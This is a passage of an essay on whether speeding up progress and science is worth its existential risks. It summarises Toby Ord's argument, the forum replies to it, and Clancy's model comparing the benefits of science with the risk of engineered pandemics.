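A leap is worthwhile if the future is worth more than 1/δ years. This threshold is 1,000 years at Stern's rate and 50,000 years at Ord's estimate for nuclear war and climate change. Someone who expects a very long future should therefore welcome the leap even if the present danger is small, but if they expect civilisation to last only a few thousand years, they should welcome it only if the present is quite dangerous.

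Ord acknowledges that an advance could still be good if it let humanity skip some risk, even if all later risk came sooner. He says this would be a different argument for progress, based on how long humanity lasts rather than how good life is. He would be delighted if somebody could make it work, but he sees difficulties, since there is little natural extinction risk for progress to remove and progress seems to be creating larger human-made risks.

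### Replies to Ord

When Ord posted the essay on a forum, one reader doubted that an advance would last, since the measurable effects of most programmes fade within decades or centuries. Ord replied that his example involves the same world reaching each stage a year earlier, and asked what would make that lead disappear. He thinks life in the year 3000 will depend mainly on how far civilisation has come, rather than on the date.

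Another participant supported Ord with a model in which progress moves up and down at random and the chance of extinction depends only on the current level of progress. In this model, jumping to a higher level loses whatever people would have enjoyed on the way there. The participant soon corrected this, saying that the jump is a loss only if humanity would probably have reached the higher level anyway. If humanity might have died out first, the jump also avoids that danger, which is the same trade-off as in the table above.

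If the lead fades, the cause of humanity's end matters less. Ord's formula for a temporary advance compares today's level with the level when the lead runs out, so the date of humanity's end doesn't affect the result. Many real policies may produce only a temporary advance.

A third reader pointed out that real policies never advance everything at once, so the choice is always about what to advance. Ord replied that his argument still matters for that choice, because if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the rest must be even worse. He suspects that the harmful parts could include much of science, technology and economic growth, while moral and institutional progress might be among the good parts.

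Others argued that a society that stops advancing will decline and become more vulnerable. Ord's essay is compatible with this view because it compares faster progress with the usual pace, not with stagnation. He adds that an argument from stability might favour raising growth from 2 percent a year, but not from 5 percent.

Whether faster progress is good or bad in Ord's analysis also depends on the value of the present. One reader thinks the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives today, and that progress will eventually end it. On this view, skipping a year is good even if humanity ends sooner. Ord agreed that this could be right, but noted that few defenders of progress would want to rely on it.

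A participant in another forum thread, *Responses to Toby Ord's critique of progress studies*, objected that Ord seems to give future years the same weight as present ones. Discounting does change the answer. In the formula above, a discount rate works like a hazard rate, because bringing the whole future a year closer makes it more valuable. At a discount rate of 2 percent, a future worth 75 years at today's level gains 1.5 years and loses one, so the advance looks good even if it brings humanity's end forward and avoids no danger. Ord answers that this would be "robbing tomorrow to pay for today", and most advocates of progress think they are offering something better.

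### A year without science

None of this shows how large the benefits of progress are compared with its dangers. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) estimates both, but the only danger he considers is engineered viruses. He compares a world where science continues as usual with one where it pauses for a year.

The pause makes people poorer and less healthy than they would have been, but only after decades. Clancy assumes that a discovery takes 20 years to become a technology and another 54 to reach the average person. After those 74 years, incomes stay 0.25 percent lower than without the pause. He credits science with about 56 percent of the growth in life expectancy, so the pause also sets health back by about seven months.

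The benefit of the pause is one less year of exposure to biological danger, because the danger starts a year later. In the model, small groups become able to design much deadlier viruses in about 2038, and from then on everyone faces an extra chance d of dying each year. Clancy calls this period a time of perils, using the phrase only for biological risks.

He illustrates the trade-off with a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. The extra year of danger kills the child with probability d, in which case the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes of well-being. The year of science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 percent better through higher income and 0.26 percent better through longer life. The gains equal the expected loss when d is about 0.19 percent a year.

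The full model gives similar answers. Clancy derives d from the forecasting tournament described earlier, whose participants included 14 biosecurity experts. He compares the benefit of each dollar spent on science with that of giving the dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. His simple model assumes that population grows indefinitely, while the more realistic one, which he prefers, assumes that population levels off and medical progress slows.

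| Estimate of the danger | Extra chance of death per year, d | Benefit, simple model | Benefit, realistic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dangerous period | 0 | 331 | 69 |
| Superforecasters | 0.0021% | 326 | 68 |
| Biosecurity experts | 0.0385% | 239 | 48 |

Science would do more harm than good only if d exceeded about 0.15 percent in the simple model or 0.13 percent in the realistic one. The lower threshold is more than three times the experts' estimate and about sixty times the superforecasters'. It corresponds to roughly ten million deaths a year, about as many as Covid-19 caused in 2021. In Clancy's model, ordinary deaths from engineered pandemics are therefore unlikely to justify a pause.

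### When the danger includes extinction

Extinction changes the result because it also destroys everything that would have come later. Clancy discounts his estimates by 2 percent a year to allow for the chance that something, which might be very advanced AI, changes the world so much that past trends are no longer a useful guide. In the main model, the value of the future after such a change doesn't depend on science, so it doesn't affect the comparison. But an extra year of exposure to extinction risk makes people less likely to reach that future.

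He estimates the yearly chance of extinction during the dangerous period at 0.00016 percent based on the superforecasters' answers and 0.023 percent based on the experts'. He then calculates how many years of the world's present well-being the later future would have to be worth for a pause to be the better choice.

| Estimate | Realistic model | Simple model |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | about 19,000 years | about 91,000 years |
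| Biosecurity experts | 95 years | about 470 years |

Almost anyone who cares about later centuries should prefer the pause if the experts' figures are right, but the superforecasters' figures justify one only if the future is very long or very prosperous. If people continued to live much as they do now but grew steadily richer, Clancy finds that reaching the threshold in the realistic model would require discounting their well-being by no more than about 0.05 percent a year. A million-year future at today's level would pass the threshold easily, so anyone who accepts Bostrom's horizon should prefer the pause on either set of figures.

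The thresholds are this low because a year of science is worth little compared with a long future. In the realistic model, with the superforecasters' estimates, the net benefit of that year equals about eleven days of the world's present well-being. Even a tiny chance of losing thousands of years of well-being outweighs this benefit, although eleven days is a great deal of well-being across eight billion people.

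### Whether science can end the danger

In Clancy's main model, science starts the dangerous period but cannot end it. The period lasts until some other change transforms the world, and that change is equally likely to come in any given year whether or not science pauses. Each year of progress therefore adds a year of danger. Under this assumption, a pause must reduce biological risk, and the only question is whether the reduction is worth the lost income and health.

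Clancy also considers the possibility that science ends the danger it creates. Researchers quickly took up work on AIDS and Covid-19, and he expects them to do the same for engineered pandemics. The experts' forecasts also support this possibility. He infers from them that the yearly chance of a major engineered pandemic rises to 0.41 percent between 2030 and 2050, then falls to 0.13 percent, even if nothing else transforms the world. If so, he concludes, faster science would be worthwhile at much higher levels of danger, but he doesn't calculate a new break-even level.

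How much this helps depends on his 2 percent yearly chance of outside change. Suppose science starts the danger in 15 years and ends it 50 years later, and an extra year of science brings both dates forward by one year. The chance that no outside change has happened is about 74 percent when the danger starts and 27 percent when it ends. The extra year therefore removes only about a third as much danger as it adds. If the yearly chance of outside change were only 0.2 percent, the extra year would remove about nine-tenths as much as it added. Even then, a one-year advance before the danger begins doesn't change how long the danger lasts, as with the early delays discussed before.

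It may also be too late for a pause to help. Scientists may already have published all the research needed to make such viruses, and the only things missing may be better AI or cheaper equipment. A pause in basic research would then not delay the danger at all, and science would be worthwhile in Clancy's model no matter how large the danger was.

Clancy puts a 3 in 4 chance on the superforecasters being right. He suspects that people who worried more about AI are pessimistic in general, because they also gave much higher odds of natural disasters such as asteroid impacts. Experts who forecast biological attacks for 2013 to 2022 also expected nearly three, going by their middle estimates, but only one occurred. If the biosecurity experts are right, he thinks there is an even chance that a pause would come too late to matter, and an even chance that science could end the danger. That leaves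 about a 6 percent chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

By a rough calculation with Clancy's realistic model, a 6 percent chance is enough to favour a pause if the later future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present well-being, leaving aside the cases in which science lowers the risk. Clancy accepts that the stakes in the bad case could dominate the decision, but declines to work out an overall answer because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and safer science as two separate goals, with more weight on speed.
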